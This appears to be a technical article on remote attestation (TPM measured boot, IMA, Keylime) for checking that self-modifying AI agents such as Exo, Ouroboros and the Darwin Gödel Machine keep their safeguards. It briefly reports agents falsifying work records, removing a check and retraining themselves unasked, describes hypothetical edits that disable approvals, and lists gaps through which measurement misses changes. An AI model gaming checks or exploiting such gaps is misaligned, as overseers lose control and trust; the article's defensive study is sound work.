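# Verifying by Remote Attestation That a Self-Modifying Agent Still Runs Its Safeguards

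## Self-modifying agents and what remote attestation can claim

An AI agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and calls other services until it has finished a task. To do this, the model needs ordinary software, called the harness, which builds its input, carries out the actions it chooses and keeps its memory from one step to the next. Researchers have now built self-modifying agents, which edit their own harness, usually without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes).

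The harness also contains most of the limits on what an agent can do. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan et al., 2026) lists seven functions of a harness, one of which covers sandboxes, permissions, approvals and logs. An agent that can freely change its harness could therefore rewrite its limits along with its tools. A bank or a regulator that depends on the agent cannot see inside the machine, and might reasonably want proof that the limits are still there. The established technique for getting such proof is remote attestation, in which a machine gives a distant party signed evidence of what software it runs. It works most simply for software that changes only when a publisher releases an update, whereas a self-modifying agent also changes its own software.

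### Agents that rewrite their own harness

The usual reference point for self-modifying agents is the Darwin Gödel Machine. The name comes from computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that would rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. They started with one simple coding agent, a frozen commercial model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scorers with few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own Python code. The new agent then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

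After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The edits behind the rise were fairly mundane. One let the agent view a file by line instead of whole, and another had it attempt a task several times and use a second model to choose the best attempt. The agents could not change the archive or the rule for picking parents. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary for general readers, also reports that some versions falsified records of their work or removed a check that the researchers had put in. The developers found out because the archive keeps a traceable history of every change.

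Eighteen months later, the Darwin Gödel Machine is far cheaper to run. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, reran it with a newer model on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Its score rose from 60.0% to 86.7% in about 43 hours, for about $45, whereas the original run took two weeks. Their own method, ELITE, writes seven variants of the agent, compares their code and combines the parts that fit together, without running the task tests. It reached 85.6% in about five hours for about $8. Some of these gains carry over poorly to other tasks. On two other benchmarks, the rerun Darwin Gödel Machine ended about a point below where it began, though ELITE improved on both. Lee (2026), in *RRSI*, reported gains of up to 14.1 points on the tasks that guided the edits and up to 4.7 elsewhere.

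*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run without help in which one research agent proposed 99 rewrites of another of similar design. Seven passed a fixed rule that compares scores on hidden data. Exo (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most relevant system for attestation, because it edits its harness in the middle of a task but is not permitted to edit a protected layer beneath it. It is already in production use and has handled roughly ten thousand tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the field and finds systems that keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing the next ones, but no unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

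Even an agent's weights can change. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own weights and gain 6.6 points on unseen problems. In a test from Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), a coding agent retrained and replaced its own model without being told to. An attestation scheme that covered only the harness would miss both kinds of change.

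### Three claims of different kinds

An outsider might want to verify three safeguards in a self-modifying agent: its rate limits, its protected files and its audit record. The Infinity Machine, a research agent that edits its own harness, has something close to each. According to *Infinity Machine* (2026), a spending cap ends a run at the next model call after the cost reaches the limit, the agent works on a read-only root file system, and the system logs each approval and the grounds for it. Verifying each of these safeguards requires quite different evidence.

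A protected file is the easy case. To check that its content has not changed, the verifier compares the file's current fingerprint with the fingerprint of the approved version. The comparison shows whether the file matched the approved version at the moment of measurement, but not at any other time.

A rate limit works only if its count persists. Suppose an agent may make 100 payments a day and has made 90. If that count is lost, the limit fails even if the code enforcing it is unchanged. An administrator can cause this innocently by restoring that morning's backup after a crash, which resets the counter to zero (a rollback). The limit also fails if the agent runs as two copies with separate counters, because together they can make 200 payments. These are mishaps in ordinary software, but self-modifying agents routinely copy, replace and restore themselves. *Authorization for Self-Modifying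 AI Agent Populations* (2026) addresses this problem and argues that validating a new version does not determine how several versions running at once divide one set of permissions.

Attesting to the audit record means claiming that nobody has altered its entries and that none are missing. The first claim is similar to the one made about the protected file, except that the log keeps growing. The second is harder to verify because an action that was never logged leaves nothing to compare. Establishing that the log is complete requires some reason, beyond the log itself, to believe that every action had to pass through the component that writes it, which depends on how the whole system is built.

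### Hashes, signatures and roles

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so 32 bytes can identify a program of any size. In attestation, the hash a machine computes of code or data when loading it is called a measurement. The measurement that a verifier expects from approved software is called a reference value.

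A hash on its own proves little, because anyone can copy the correct one. A digital signature ties the hash to a source. The signer produces the signature with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this message. An attestation key is a signing key that belongs to the machine's hardware or firmware and that the software under examination cannot access. Anyone who extracts this key can sign any measurement they like.

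*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary for remote attestation. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, but it has only informational status. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the attester can measure and sign properly.

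RFC 9334 also divides the attester into a measuring environment and a measured environment, and the measured one must be unable to tamper with the other. The agent's harness is in the measured environment. The measuring environment, whether it is firmware that sends measurements to a security chip called a TPM or the hardware behind an isolated enclave, must therefore be somewhere the agent can't edit.

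### One exchange, from random number to verdict

Suppose a bank accepts payment orders from a customer's agent only while the agent runs an approved harness. The chip maker has already put an attestation key into the server's hardware and issued a certificate for it. The publisher of the harness has given the verifier the hash of the approved version. An exchange then goes like this:

1. The server contacts the bank with a payment order. The bank obtains a fresh random number (a nonce) from the verifier and passes it to the server.
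2. The measuring component on the server combines the hash of the harness with the random number and signs the two together. This is the attestation report.
3. The server sends the report to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier without having to read it.
4. The verifier checks that the certificate is genuine, that the signature fits the certified key, that the random number is the one it issued a moment ago, and that the measurement matches a reference value.
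5. The verifier returns a verdict with an expiry time. The bank applies its own rules and takes the order or refuses it.

The random number shows that the report is fresh. Without it, a server could send a genuine report from last week, before the harness changed. Trustworthy synchronised clocks can also establish freshness, as can identifiers that a third party broadcasts at intervals.

But a newly signed report can contain out-of-date information because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, the machine may have generated a value long before the random number arrived. Many systems measure a program only once, when it loads. This does little harm if the program then runs unchanged for a month. But if an agent edits itself during a task, a report signed one second ago might contain a hash from this morning. The state can also change just after the report is sent, and according to RFC 9334,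 designers can narrow that gap but never close it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible view from safety research in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a review of several hundred papers. They want evidence gathered repeatedly as an agent changes, instead of one-time measurements.

### What a matching hash leaves open

If the exchange succeeds, the bank knows which program the server loaded. But it can't tell from the hash whether that program keeps to its rate limit unless somebody has studied the program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits how far that study can be automated. No single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. People can still prove such properties for particular programs, and short ones written with proof in mind are the most promising.

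A match gives about as much assurance as the review behind the reference value. A thorough review is realistic for a few hundred lines of code that count payments, but much less so for a whole agent, partly because most of the agent's behaviour comes from the model. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the model under the best agent from their SWE-bench run, the agent solved 33.0% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini and 59.5% with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A hash that covered the agent's code but not the choice of model would have been identical in both trials. The researchers also accessed the models over the network from their providers, so a measurement of their own machine couldn't have included the weights.

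### Approved edits and harmful edits look alike

Self-modification adds a more basic difficulty because every edit changes the hash. One ELITE run merged two small improvements that made the agent read a command's full output and detect whether the command had failed. By contrast, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a hypothetical series of edits in which an agent loosens a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool permission to write, and finally disables the approval that governed the tool. A verifier comparing hashes can't distinguish these cases, because a changed hash doesn't show how large the edit was or what it affected. The verifier would block all improvement if it required the old hash, but it would no longer be verifying the agent if it accepted any new one.

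A reviewer could approve versions one at a time, adding each approved edit to the set of acceptable reference values that RFC 9334 allows the verifier to hold. But the reviewer would have to work quickly. In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed most closely, the agent adopted five new versions, and such runs averaged about five hours, so a reviewer would have faced roughly one version an hour. Automated review could keep up, but it also makes mistakes. *DoppelVet* (2026) documents pairs of updates that produce identical evidence for an agent's built-in check but differ in safety. Comparing candidate updates before adopting one cut the share of runs that degraded from 30.39% to 0.43%, a large improvement, but one measured on the benchmark built to study this failure. The developers of the Infinity Machine found that two of their checking programs had been exploitable for a full iteration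 before they fixed them.

The alternative is to keep one part of the system fixed and attest only that part. Most published designs already have something like this, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive or the fixed selection rule in the eight-day run. Zhang and colleagues suggested exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest. *Ouroboros* (2026), on another self-developing coding agent, bases the division on authority, so the agent's own recovery mechanisms may evolve but the supervisor must keep the power to halt, replace or roll back the system. Attesting only a fixed part looks more workable because the reference value stays constant while the agent changes. But all three safeguards must be inside the fixed part, and the editable part must have no route to the outside world that bypasses them. A hash of the fixed part identifies the code that is supposed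 to guarantee this, but someone still has to establish that the code does so.

### Who might deceive the verifier

How much a successful exchange proves also depends on who might be trying to fake it. The agent is the weakest potential attacker because it has only software access. It can run code and edit whatever its permissions allow, but it can't touch the hardware and doesn't hold the attestation key. Proper isolation between the agent and the measuring component defends against this attacker. However, the assumption that the agent is this limited can easily fail. If the agent holds an administrator's credentials, it has the administrator's powers over the software, and the verifier should account for them.

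The operator, the person or company that runs the agent, is a stronger adversary when it owns the machine. It decides what loads, when to restart, which backup to restore and how many copies to run, so the rate limit is especially vulnerable to it. It may also have a commercial reason to exceed the limit. RFC 9334 notes that in many cases, such as mobile phones, a device's owner must not be able to modify or extract the keys inside. It also notes that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier might trust a device on its own premises but refuse the same model in someone else's building.

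Many operators rent their machines from a cloud host. The host has physical possession of the machine and normally controls the software layer beneath the operator's, so even an honest operator can't vouch for the host. Enclaves exist largely to keep the host out, so attestation from a rented machine is only as strong as the hardware's resistance to the host. Sometimes the operator and the host are the same company. The chip maker is then the only outside party vouching for the hardware, and if the company designs its own chips, no outside party vouches for it.

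## How the Exo agent edits itself above a protected layer

Exo is the clearest published example of a harness in which one part stays fixed while the agent rewrites the rest. Krentsel and colleagues designed the split to solve two practical problems, not to allow outside verification. An agent that breaks its own harness may also break the tools it needs to fix it, and a careless edit can delete the history of what the agent has already tried. They borrowed the solution from operating systems, where a small kernel manages the machine and ordinary programs run on top of it.

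Exo's protected layer holds the full history of messages and tool calls, a store of versioned files, the credentials, and the interface to the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent works). Everything else is in an editable program called the executor, including the prompts, the tools, the choice of what the model sees, and even the procedure for deciding when to edit. The protected layer has about 20,000 lines of code, and the starting executor has about 1,000.

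The executor's source files sit in the sandbox, so the agent edits them with the same tools it uses on any other code. It then requests a replacement executor. The guardian, a component of the protected layer that runs independently of the executor, builds the new version and activates it if it passes a check. The task then continues with its history and files in place, and the protected layer records the request and its outcome.

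### What the edits gain

Krentsel and colleagues compared Exo with two other harnesses, Codex and Pi, on goals that take hours in an emulation of the online game RuneScape. To raise a character's combat skills to the maximum, Exo spent $3.71 on model calls, Codex $7.26 and Pi $7.95. Exo edited itself sixteen times during that run. One early edit bundled repeated attacks into a single tool, and a later one made the tool skip targets on which it had stalled. The editing cost extra at first, and after ten minutes Exo had spent more than twice as much as Codex. Codex's total passed Exo's only after 86 minutes.

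Those are single runs. A better-controlled test used AppWorld, a benchmark of requests across everyday apps, to compare Exo with a control that started from the same harness but couldn't edit itself. Over three repeats, both passed 96.9% of the held-out tasks, but Exo cost $0.14 per task and the control $0.36. Exo also cut costs by 35% on a benchmark of service faults and by 14% on a coding benchmark, with similar success rates. So the edits mostly saved money and didn't make the agent more capable. When the goal was to complete as many different quests as possible, with little repetition to exploit, Exo was the most expensive of the three harnesses. Still, savings of this size give operators a reason to allow edits in the middle of a task, and they would lose those savings under an attestation scheme that forbids such edits.

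### The two contracts

Krentsel and colleagues write the state of a running agent at step *t* as

sₜ = (dₜ, eₜ, πₜ)

where dₜ is the stored data, eₜ is the sandbox and πₜ is the executor now running. At each step the executor chooses an operation aₜ, and the protected layer, K, carries it out:

sₜ₊₁ = K(sₜ, aₜ)

The first contract concerns storage. If H(d) is the history contained in the data, then

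H(dₜ) ≼ H(dₜ₊₁)

The symbol ≼ means that the history on the left is a prefix of the one on the right, so the new history must begin with the whole of the old one and can only add to the end. Memory files can change, but the store keeps their earlier versions.

The second contract concerns replacement. When the agent proposes a new executor π′, the guardian G returns 1 or 0:

πₜ₊₁ = π′ if G(sₜ, π′) = 1, and πₜ₊₁ = πₜ otherwise

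The new version runs only if the guardian accepts it. If not, the old one carries on.

The value of this second contract depends entirely on what G checks, and Exo's default guardian checks only that the new code builds. That stops an agent from disabling itself with a typing error, but code that builds can still do anything the protected layer allows. Krentsel and colleagues suggest stronger guardians, such as a language model that inspects the code, trial runs in a copy of the environment, or a person who approves each change, but leave these to future work.

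### What the proof covers

A short induction proves that the storage contract still holds after any number of edits. Suppose the contract holds at the start, every operation affecting protected state goes through K, and every operation K permits preserves the contract. Then the contract holds after the first step and, by the same reasoning, after each later one. The proof doesn't depend on what the agent writes into its executor, so a verifier can ignore the editable code altogether.

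Similarly, if the guardian G accepts only programs with some property C, and the first executor has C, then every later executor has C when it is installed. A verifier that trusts the guardian can therefore infer that even versions nobody outside has seen had C when they were installed. With the default guardian, C means that the program compiles. A more useful C would have to be something a program can check, which rules out a general test for good behaviour.

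Krentsel and colleagues point out that the proof assumes nobody has direct access to the storage and no administrator has unrestricted power to delete. They also say that Exo's development configuration, which leaves much of the system writable, does not enforce the restrictions. Whether the software satisfies the contracts therefore depends on its configuration. The contracts also don't guarantee progress, so if an executor hangs, something independent must have the authority to stop it and start a fallback. Rolling back the executor doesn't reverse effects outside the system, such as payments.

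The proof is also about the equations, and it assumes that K's actual code preserves the history. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) narrow this gap with an Amazon harness written in Lean, a language that can express both programs and machine-checked proofs about them. Their theorems cover checks in the running program itself, and the compiler rejects any edit that would violate a theorem. One theorem establishes that a new agent never receives wider permissions than its parent. They do not claim a safety theorem for a whole session, and their proofs rest on a trusted base that includes the Lean compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel and the model provider's interface.

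### A kernel that guards the grade

The Infinity Machine has a protected layer to stop the agent from changing its own grade. This layer, called the kernel, contains the scoring programs, the archive of versions, the budget controls and the gate that accepts or rejects edits. The editable part, called the genome, contains prompts, tools, skills and accumulated advice.

This gate checks far more than Exo's default guardian does. The kernel first checks that a proposed edit touches only genome files, changes at most twelve of them and leaves every kernel file identical byte for byte. It then runs the new version on two sets of tasks. It accepts the edit if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version. If a score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review, presumably because such a jump is more likely to come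 from a scoring flaw than a real improvement.

The gate has graded only one version that the system derived for itself, and rejected it. That version scored slightly higher but cost about twice as much. All the reported discoveries came from the initial genome, so the gate's behaviour over a long series of accepted edits is unknown. Meanwhile, the human operator repeatedly changed the kernel to fix bugs and, on three occasions, to add new search strategies written by hand. Each of those changes would have given the kernel a new hash and required a new reference value, even though the agent had edited nothing.

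The operator added the spending cap after one run cost $7.15 and pushed a session with a $10 budget to $13.88. The default is now $4 per run, which a run can overshoot by roughly the price of one model call because the kernel checks only between calls. Some costs from sessions that ended abruptly never reached the totals, and three runs that ended before scoring are missing from the run records. The causes were accidents, such as a closed terminal window, which shows that a system can easily lose entries that a limit or an audit depends on without any attempt to hide them.

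### Guarded files and the operator's authority

Ouroboros has the longest field record of these systems. Its launcher and supervisor sit outside the code that the agent edits. Inside that code, certain governance files have extra protection, including a written constitution that reviewers use to judge every change. Ordinary write tools can't alter these files. *Ouroboros* describes three modes, and the owner's choice of mode determines whether the agent can edit the governance files at all. "Light" blocks all edits to the agent's own code, "advanced" permits ordinary edits but guards the governance files, and "pro" permits edits even to the guarded files if they pass review.

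For each proposed change, the system computes a fingerprint, has a panel of language models review the change, and recomputes the fingerprint before adopting the change. It aborts if anything changed during the review. Hope, an instance that has been running since February 2026, made 1,085 commits to its own code in 161 days, almost seven a day. The panel recently blocked 63.5% of attempts, but its members may share blind spots with the agent. An outside verifier that measured all of Hope's code would need several new reference values every day and have to rely on this panel for most of them.

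The operator has a separate authenticated channel for stopping the agent and setting its budget. The supervisor reads the emergency stop command before the agent handles it, then kills every process. The spending limit is kept outside the agent, and the agent's ordinary tools can't raise it. These controls keep the operator in charge of the agent, but they wouldn't reassure a bank that is worried about the operator, who can raise the limit.

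The protection in Ouroboros probably comes more from the supervisor and the blocked write tools than from the constitution's wording. In an experiment by Shah and Kathrotia (2026), reported in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, an optimiser added a written rule telling a coding agent not to finish with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from one project, the share of runs that finished this way rose from 15% to 30%. When the harness instead contained code that stopped the agent from finishing this way, the share fell to zero. The sample is small, but the result supports their general rule that an editable harness must never control its own permissions, grader or audit logs.

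### How the designs treat the three safeguards

| System | Rate limits | Protected files | Audit record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exo | Records the cost of model calls; neither contract caps spending | Keeps the protected layer outside the agent's editing authority | Lets the history grow but not shrink, if all access goes through the protected layer |
| Infinity Machine | Checks a cap before each model call | Rejects any edit that alters a kernel file | Records tool calls in the kernel; crashes have lost some runs |
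| Ouroboros | Keeps the spending limit outside the agent, under the operator's control | Guards governance files, unless the owner selects "pro" | Keeps a version history and review records |
| L3M | Gives each agent a budget that it can't write to | Denies the agent write access to its own permissions | Lets only the harness write the log, before each action starts |

Protected files get the strongest treatment, as expected in designs meant mainly to keep certain code out of the agent's reach.

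Rate limits are weaker, especially when an agent has copies. Exo can fork an agent from an earlier point in its history. Each fork's history properly extends the shared past, so the storage contract holds for both, but a payment count derived from that history would start from the same number in each. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* addresses this with a ledger outside all the agents. When a version forks, the ledger retires it and activates its successors in a single step, dividing the remaining budget between them. A rollback creates a new version with a new number and doesn't restore money already spent. A code hash can't replace the ledger because it can't tell copies of the same program apart. The ledger protects only actions that pass through it. Its prototype gave the expected answer on all 32 test decisions, but it doesn't authenticate callers or use digital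 signatures, both of which an outside party would need.

L3M has the most useful detail on audit records. Its harness stores an entry before starting the action that the entry authorises, so an action taken through the harness can't go unrecorded. This order of steps is a reason to believe the log is complete, which can't be established from the log alone. A crash can still leave an entry for an action whose result is unknown.

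### What an outsider can check

Exo, the Infinity Machine and Ouroboros don't give third parties evidence that the protected layer now running is the published one, so outsiders must trust the operator. Exo and Ouroboros are open source, but reading their code doesn't show which build an operator started or with which settings. A verifier would also have to know which release to expect, because the code may change. In Exo's README, Krentsel and colleagues describe it as early software with an unstable public interface.

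Some of the checks resemble attestation, but an operator who altered the protected layer could alter them too. The Infinity Machine's byte-for-byte check essentially compares a measurement with a reference value, but the kernel runs it on the operator's own machine, and no independent key signs the result. The Ouroboros benchmark launchers that "attest" the starting code and the runtime are also the operator's own programs.

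Outsiders can verify some of what these agents produce. The Infinity Machine's developer published several mathematical results along with the programs that check them, so anyone can rerun the checks without trusting the kernel. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes another fixed runtime around an editable workspace, in which Lean alone checks whether the agent has proved a theorem. Outsiders can recheck a finished proof no matter who wrote it, but they have no comparable way to recheck that an agent made no more than 100 payments yesterday.

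*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* proposes catching unauthorised changes to a harness by comparing the recorded changes with an independent observer's view of the system's state. In these three systems, the operator supplies both the record and the observation. Shah and Kathrotia list verifiable safety guarantees for self-modifying code among the field's open problems.

### One hash for the part that stays the same

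The split makes the problem much easier. During the combat run, a verifier that measured the whole harness could have received a new hash after each of sixteen edits, but the hash of the protected layer alone would have stayed the same throughout. Reviewers would have to study the layer's 20,000 lines once per release, and the induction would then show that the storage contract still held after every later edit. That is still a lot of code to review, twenty times as much as the initial version of the executor that ran above it.

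The measurement has to cover settings as well as code, because otherwise a verifier couldn't distinguish Exo's enforcing configuration from its development one, or "advanced" mode from "pro". It should also cover the guardian's acceptance rules. The payment credential has to stay inside the protected layer, or payments could bypass the counter. Exo keeps credentials out of the sandbox's files, but Krentsel and colleagues note that authorised reads and the executor's own tools may still expose credentials to the model.

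History and spending counts change with every action, so their hash can't stay constant. A rollback shortens the history without changing the protected layer's hash. A verifier therefore needs evidence that the current history and counts continue from the last ones it received. Logs that outsiders can check are designed to provide this evidence.

For repetitive work, a simpler option is to let the agent adapt first, then freeze the harness and have a verifier measure every line of it. When Exo repeated the combat task on a new account, it reused the harness it had already built, made no further edits and spent $1.92. With a frozen harness, the agent couldn't adapt its code during the task, and its memory would still change. Either way, the hash has to come from something beneath the measured code that the agent can't edit, and on an ordinary server the start-up process is the natural place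 to take it.

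## Measured boot on a Linux server watched by Keylime

An ordinary Linux server can hash the protected layer using technology much older than self-modifying agents. The firmware hashes each stage of start-up, a TPM stores the results, and the Linux kernel then hashes files as programs open them. Keylime, an open-source project under the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, collects this evidence from remote machines and compares it with a list of approved files. Red Hat and SUSE document Keylime for their versions of Linux, so an operator could set it up today.

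### From the first firmware code to the kernel

A server starts in stages. The firmware loads a bootloader, which loads the Linux kernel. In measured boot, each stage finishes its own work, hashes the next stage, adds the hash to a log, sends it to the TPM and only then hands over control (Bohling, Mueller and colleagues, 2020, *Subverting Linux’ Integrity Measurement Architecture*). A tampered kernel can't stop the bootloader from recording its hash, because the hash is in the TPM before the kernel runs.

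Nothing measures the first piece of code before it runs. According to SUSE, this code computes its own hash and the next stage's. Malicious code could report a false hash of itself, so the verifier has to trust this first piece, and manufacturers typically make it unchangeable. On the example server in Keylime's *Attestation Security*, a small separate computer on the motherboard loads the firmware and checks that it is authentic.

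A TPM that follows the current standard, TPM 2.0, has 24 registers for measurements. Software can't write a value of its choice into the registers used during start-up. It can only send a measurement, which the TPM combines with what the register already holds:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. This operation is called extending the register.

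Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example of the rule uses two-digit numbers. Suppose H joins the old value and the measurement into a four-digit number, multiplies it by 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The approved measurements are 52 for the firmware, 38 for the bootloader and 19 for the kernel. Someone then changes the bootloader, and its measurement becomes 39. The register starts at 00 in both cases.

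| Stage measured | Approved start-up | Changed bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | H(00 ‖ 52) = 73 | H(00 ‖ 52) = 73 |
| Bootloader | H(73 ‖ 38) = 53 | H(73 ‖ 39) = 60 |
| Kernel | H(53 ‖ 19) = 82 | H(60 ‖ 19) = 35 |

In the first row, 52 × 7 is 364, which leaves 73 after division by 97. The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final values differ because each value depends on everything before it. The order of the measurements also matters, so the register would end at 41 if it received the kernel's measurement before the bootloader's. With only 97 possible values, anyone could find an extra measurement that brings 35 back to 82. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody has a practical way to find such a measurement for it.

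### The event log and the signed report

From a final value of 35, the verifier can tell that something differed from the approved start-up, but not what. To find out what changed, it needs the event log, which lists each measurement in order with a label such as "Bootloader". Software on the machine could alter this log, so the verifier replays it, starting from zero and applying the extend rule to each entry. If someone edited the log to show 38 for the changed bootloader, the replay would give 82, but the register would still hold 35.

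The TPM signs the register values together with the verifier's random number, using an attestation key that is meant never to leave the TPM. A second key, which the manufacturer certifies, lets the verifier confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. The manufacturer's certificate doesn't identify the server that contains the TPM, and Keylime doesn't check this by default, so its users need their own record of which key belongs to which server. Without one, a verifier might accept a report from a different machine.

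A TPM also can't check whether a measurement is true. It extends a register with whatever hash it receives, so a malicious bootloader could send the approved kernel's hash and load another kernel. The verifier can detect such a bootloader because the firmware has already measured it, and its hash would differ from the approved bootloader's.

Secure Boot covers the same stages, but each stage checks the digital signature on the next and refuses to run it if the signature is invalid. Measured boot doesn't block anything, so a tampered kernel starts normally but leaves its hash in the TPM. Many machines use both. Secure Boot alone gives an outsider fairly weak evidence, because it accepts anything an authorised vendor has signed, including an old bootloader with a known vulnerability. Revoking the old signatures is difficult because machines that depend on them would stop booting. Keylime therefore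 recommends checking the bootloader's hash against a list of current versions. For the same reason, a verifier needs the hash of an agent's protected layer to rule out an old, flawed release, since a signature shows who published the layer but not whether the release is current.

### Measuring files after start-up

Measured boot ends when the kernel starts, so it does not cover an agent's harness, which loads later. The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), part of Linux since 2009, measures the files that programs use. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for detecting cheating in online games, briefly describes how it works. When a program starts or loads a shared library, IMA hashes the file, adds the hash to its own log and extends register 10 of the TPM. The log's first entry summarises the boot registers, which ties the list of files to the boot that preceded it.

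A policy determines which files IMA measures. According to Bohling and colleagues, the standard built-in policy covers kernel modules, programs, files loaded into memory for execution, and every file the administrator account (root) opens for reading. IMA can also refuse access to a file whose hash or signature is wrong, a feature called appraisal. In an example from Red Hat's *Enhancing security with the kernel integrity subsystem*, someone copies a standard network tool to a temporary directory, the copy loses its signature, and the kernel refuses to run it. An operator could use appraisal to stop altered programs in the protected layer from running, and measurement to give outsiders evidence of what did run.

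IMA normally hashes a whole file once, when a program first uses it. Two other Linux features, dm-verity and fs-verity, check data each time the kernel reads it from disk. Both divide the data into blocks, hash each block, and then hash those hashes repeatedly until a single root hash remains. When the kernel reads a block, it recomputes the hashes from that block up to the root, and the read fails if they don't match. Dm-verity protects a whole read-only file system. Fs-verity protects individual files on a writable one, and *fs-verity*, in the Linux kernel documentation, recommends it for files that need separate updates. IMA can record the fs-verity hash instead of computing its own.

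This arrangement suits an agent with a protected layer, because the operator could put that layer on a dm-verity file system and the editable harness on an ordinary one. The agent could rewrite its harness freely, while any change to the protected files on disk would cause an error. But dm-verity can't establish that the machine is running those files and not another copy from elsewhere. Fs-verity has a similar limit, because it fixes a file's content but doesn't prevent someone from replacing the whole file with another of the same name. With either, the verifier still needs IMA's record of what ran.

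### How Keylime checks a machine

Keylime installs a small reporting program, called an agent, on each monitored machine. This kind of agent has nothing to do with AI. A registrar stores the TPMs' public keys, and a verifier on another machine checks the agents' reports.

*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes one round of attestation. The verifier sends a random number and a list of the registers to report. The monitored machine returns a signed report along with the boot log and the IMA log. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, replays the logs against the registers, and compares the files in the IMA log with the approved list. In its simplest form, this list is a set of hashes of untampered files. A single file that doesn't match fails the machine, as Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring* explains. The verifier repeats the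 round at regular intervals.

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports an experiment in which Keylime took less than a second to detect that a server had run a script that wasn't on the list. Keylime could then revoke the keys for the server's network and disk encryption, which would isolate the server. The paper also reports no noticeable slowdown when compiling the Linux kernel with IMA measuring everything that root ran or read. However, Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring* warns that measuring large numbers of files might significantly affect performance. An agent that runs many short commands should probably be tested before anyone relies on the kernel compilation result.

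However often Keylime checks a server, it can't reverse an unauthorised payment that an agent makes between checks. It can, however, send the machine an encrypted file that is decrypted only if the system complies with both the TPM policy and the approved list. A bank could deliver a payment credential this way, so that a server with an altered protected layer would never receive it. A server altered after receiving the credential would still have it, so the bank would also need a way to cancel it.

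### When an agent edits its own files

If an agent overwrites a program in its protected layer, perhaps while trying to fix a bug, IMA hashes the altered program when it next starts, logs the hash and extends register 10. Keylime finds the unlisted hash in its next round and fails the machine. Restoring the original file doesn't remove the log entry. A restart clears the registers, but the machine then measures the firmware, kernel and protected layer again as they load. This is a strong check on protected files, and it doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it changed.

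Keylime would fail the machine for a useful edit too. To avoid approving every new version, the operator could add the editable harness's directory to Keylime's exclusion list. IMA still measures excluded files, but Keylime ignores changes to them. The exclusions then mark the boundary between the editable harness and the protected layer, and an overly broad entry could exempt a protected file. An outside party should therefore review the exclusions as carefully as the approved hashes. Keylime has a tool for signing these policies, which would let the outside party confirm that the policy in use is the one it reviewed.

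This method can verify much less about rate limits and audit records, because they depend on files that are supposed to change. openSUSE's *Notes about the IMA policy* accompany a sample policy that filters out the changing parts of a system, including logs and temporary files. That is reasonable for most servers, since nobody can approve a changing file's hash in advance, but an agent's payment count and audit record are files of this kind. Keylime can show that the approved counting program started, but not that its count is correct, so it wouldn't detect a rollback. TPMs offer counters that can only increase, and a protected layer could use one to detect that its saved count was out of date. The layer's designer would have to add this check, because neither the boot registers nor the list of files includes such a counter.

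### What the list of files leaves out

Even for code, IMA's record of an agent is incomplete. Many harnesses are written in interpreted languages, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's is in Python. To run a Python harness, Linux starts the Python interpreter, which then reads most of the harness as if it were data. IMA records the interpreter's hash, which is the same whatever the harness contains. The built-in policy also covers files that the interpreter reads, but only if root opens them, and a careful operator wouldn't run an agent as root. Prompts have the same problem because Linux treats them as ordinary text files, although changing a prompt can alter an agent's behaviour as much as changing its code.

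An operator can write a policy that covers these files, and some extensions help. *PDRIMA* (2025), which reviews two decades of work on IMA, lists one called USIM for text files that IMA doesn't normally cover. Since version 6.14, released in early 2025, the Linux kernel has also let an interpreter check whether it may run a script, and IMA can measure the script at that point. But developers have to add this check to each interpreter.

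IMA has no file to hash when code exists only in memory. Agents often create such code in normal work, for example by generating a short script and running it without saving it. Bohling and colleagues list scripts passed directly as input among IMA's known measurement gaps, along with small programs that users load into the running kernel.

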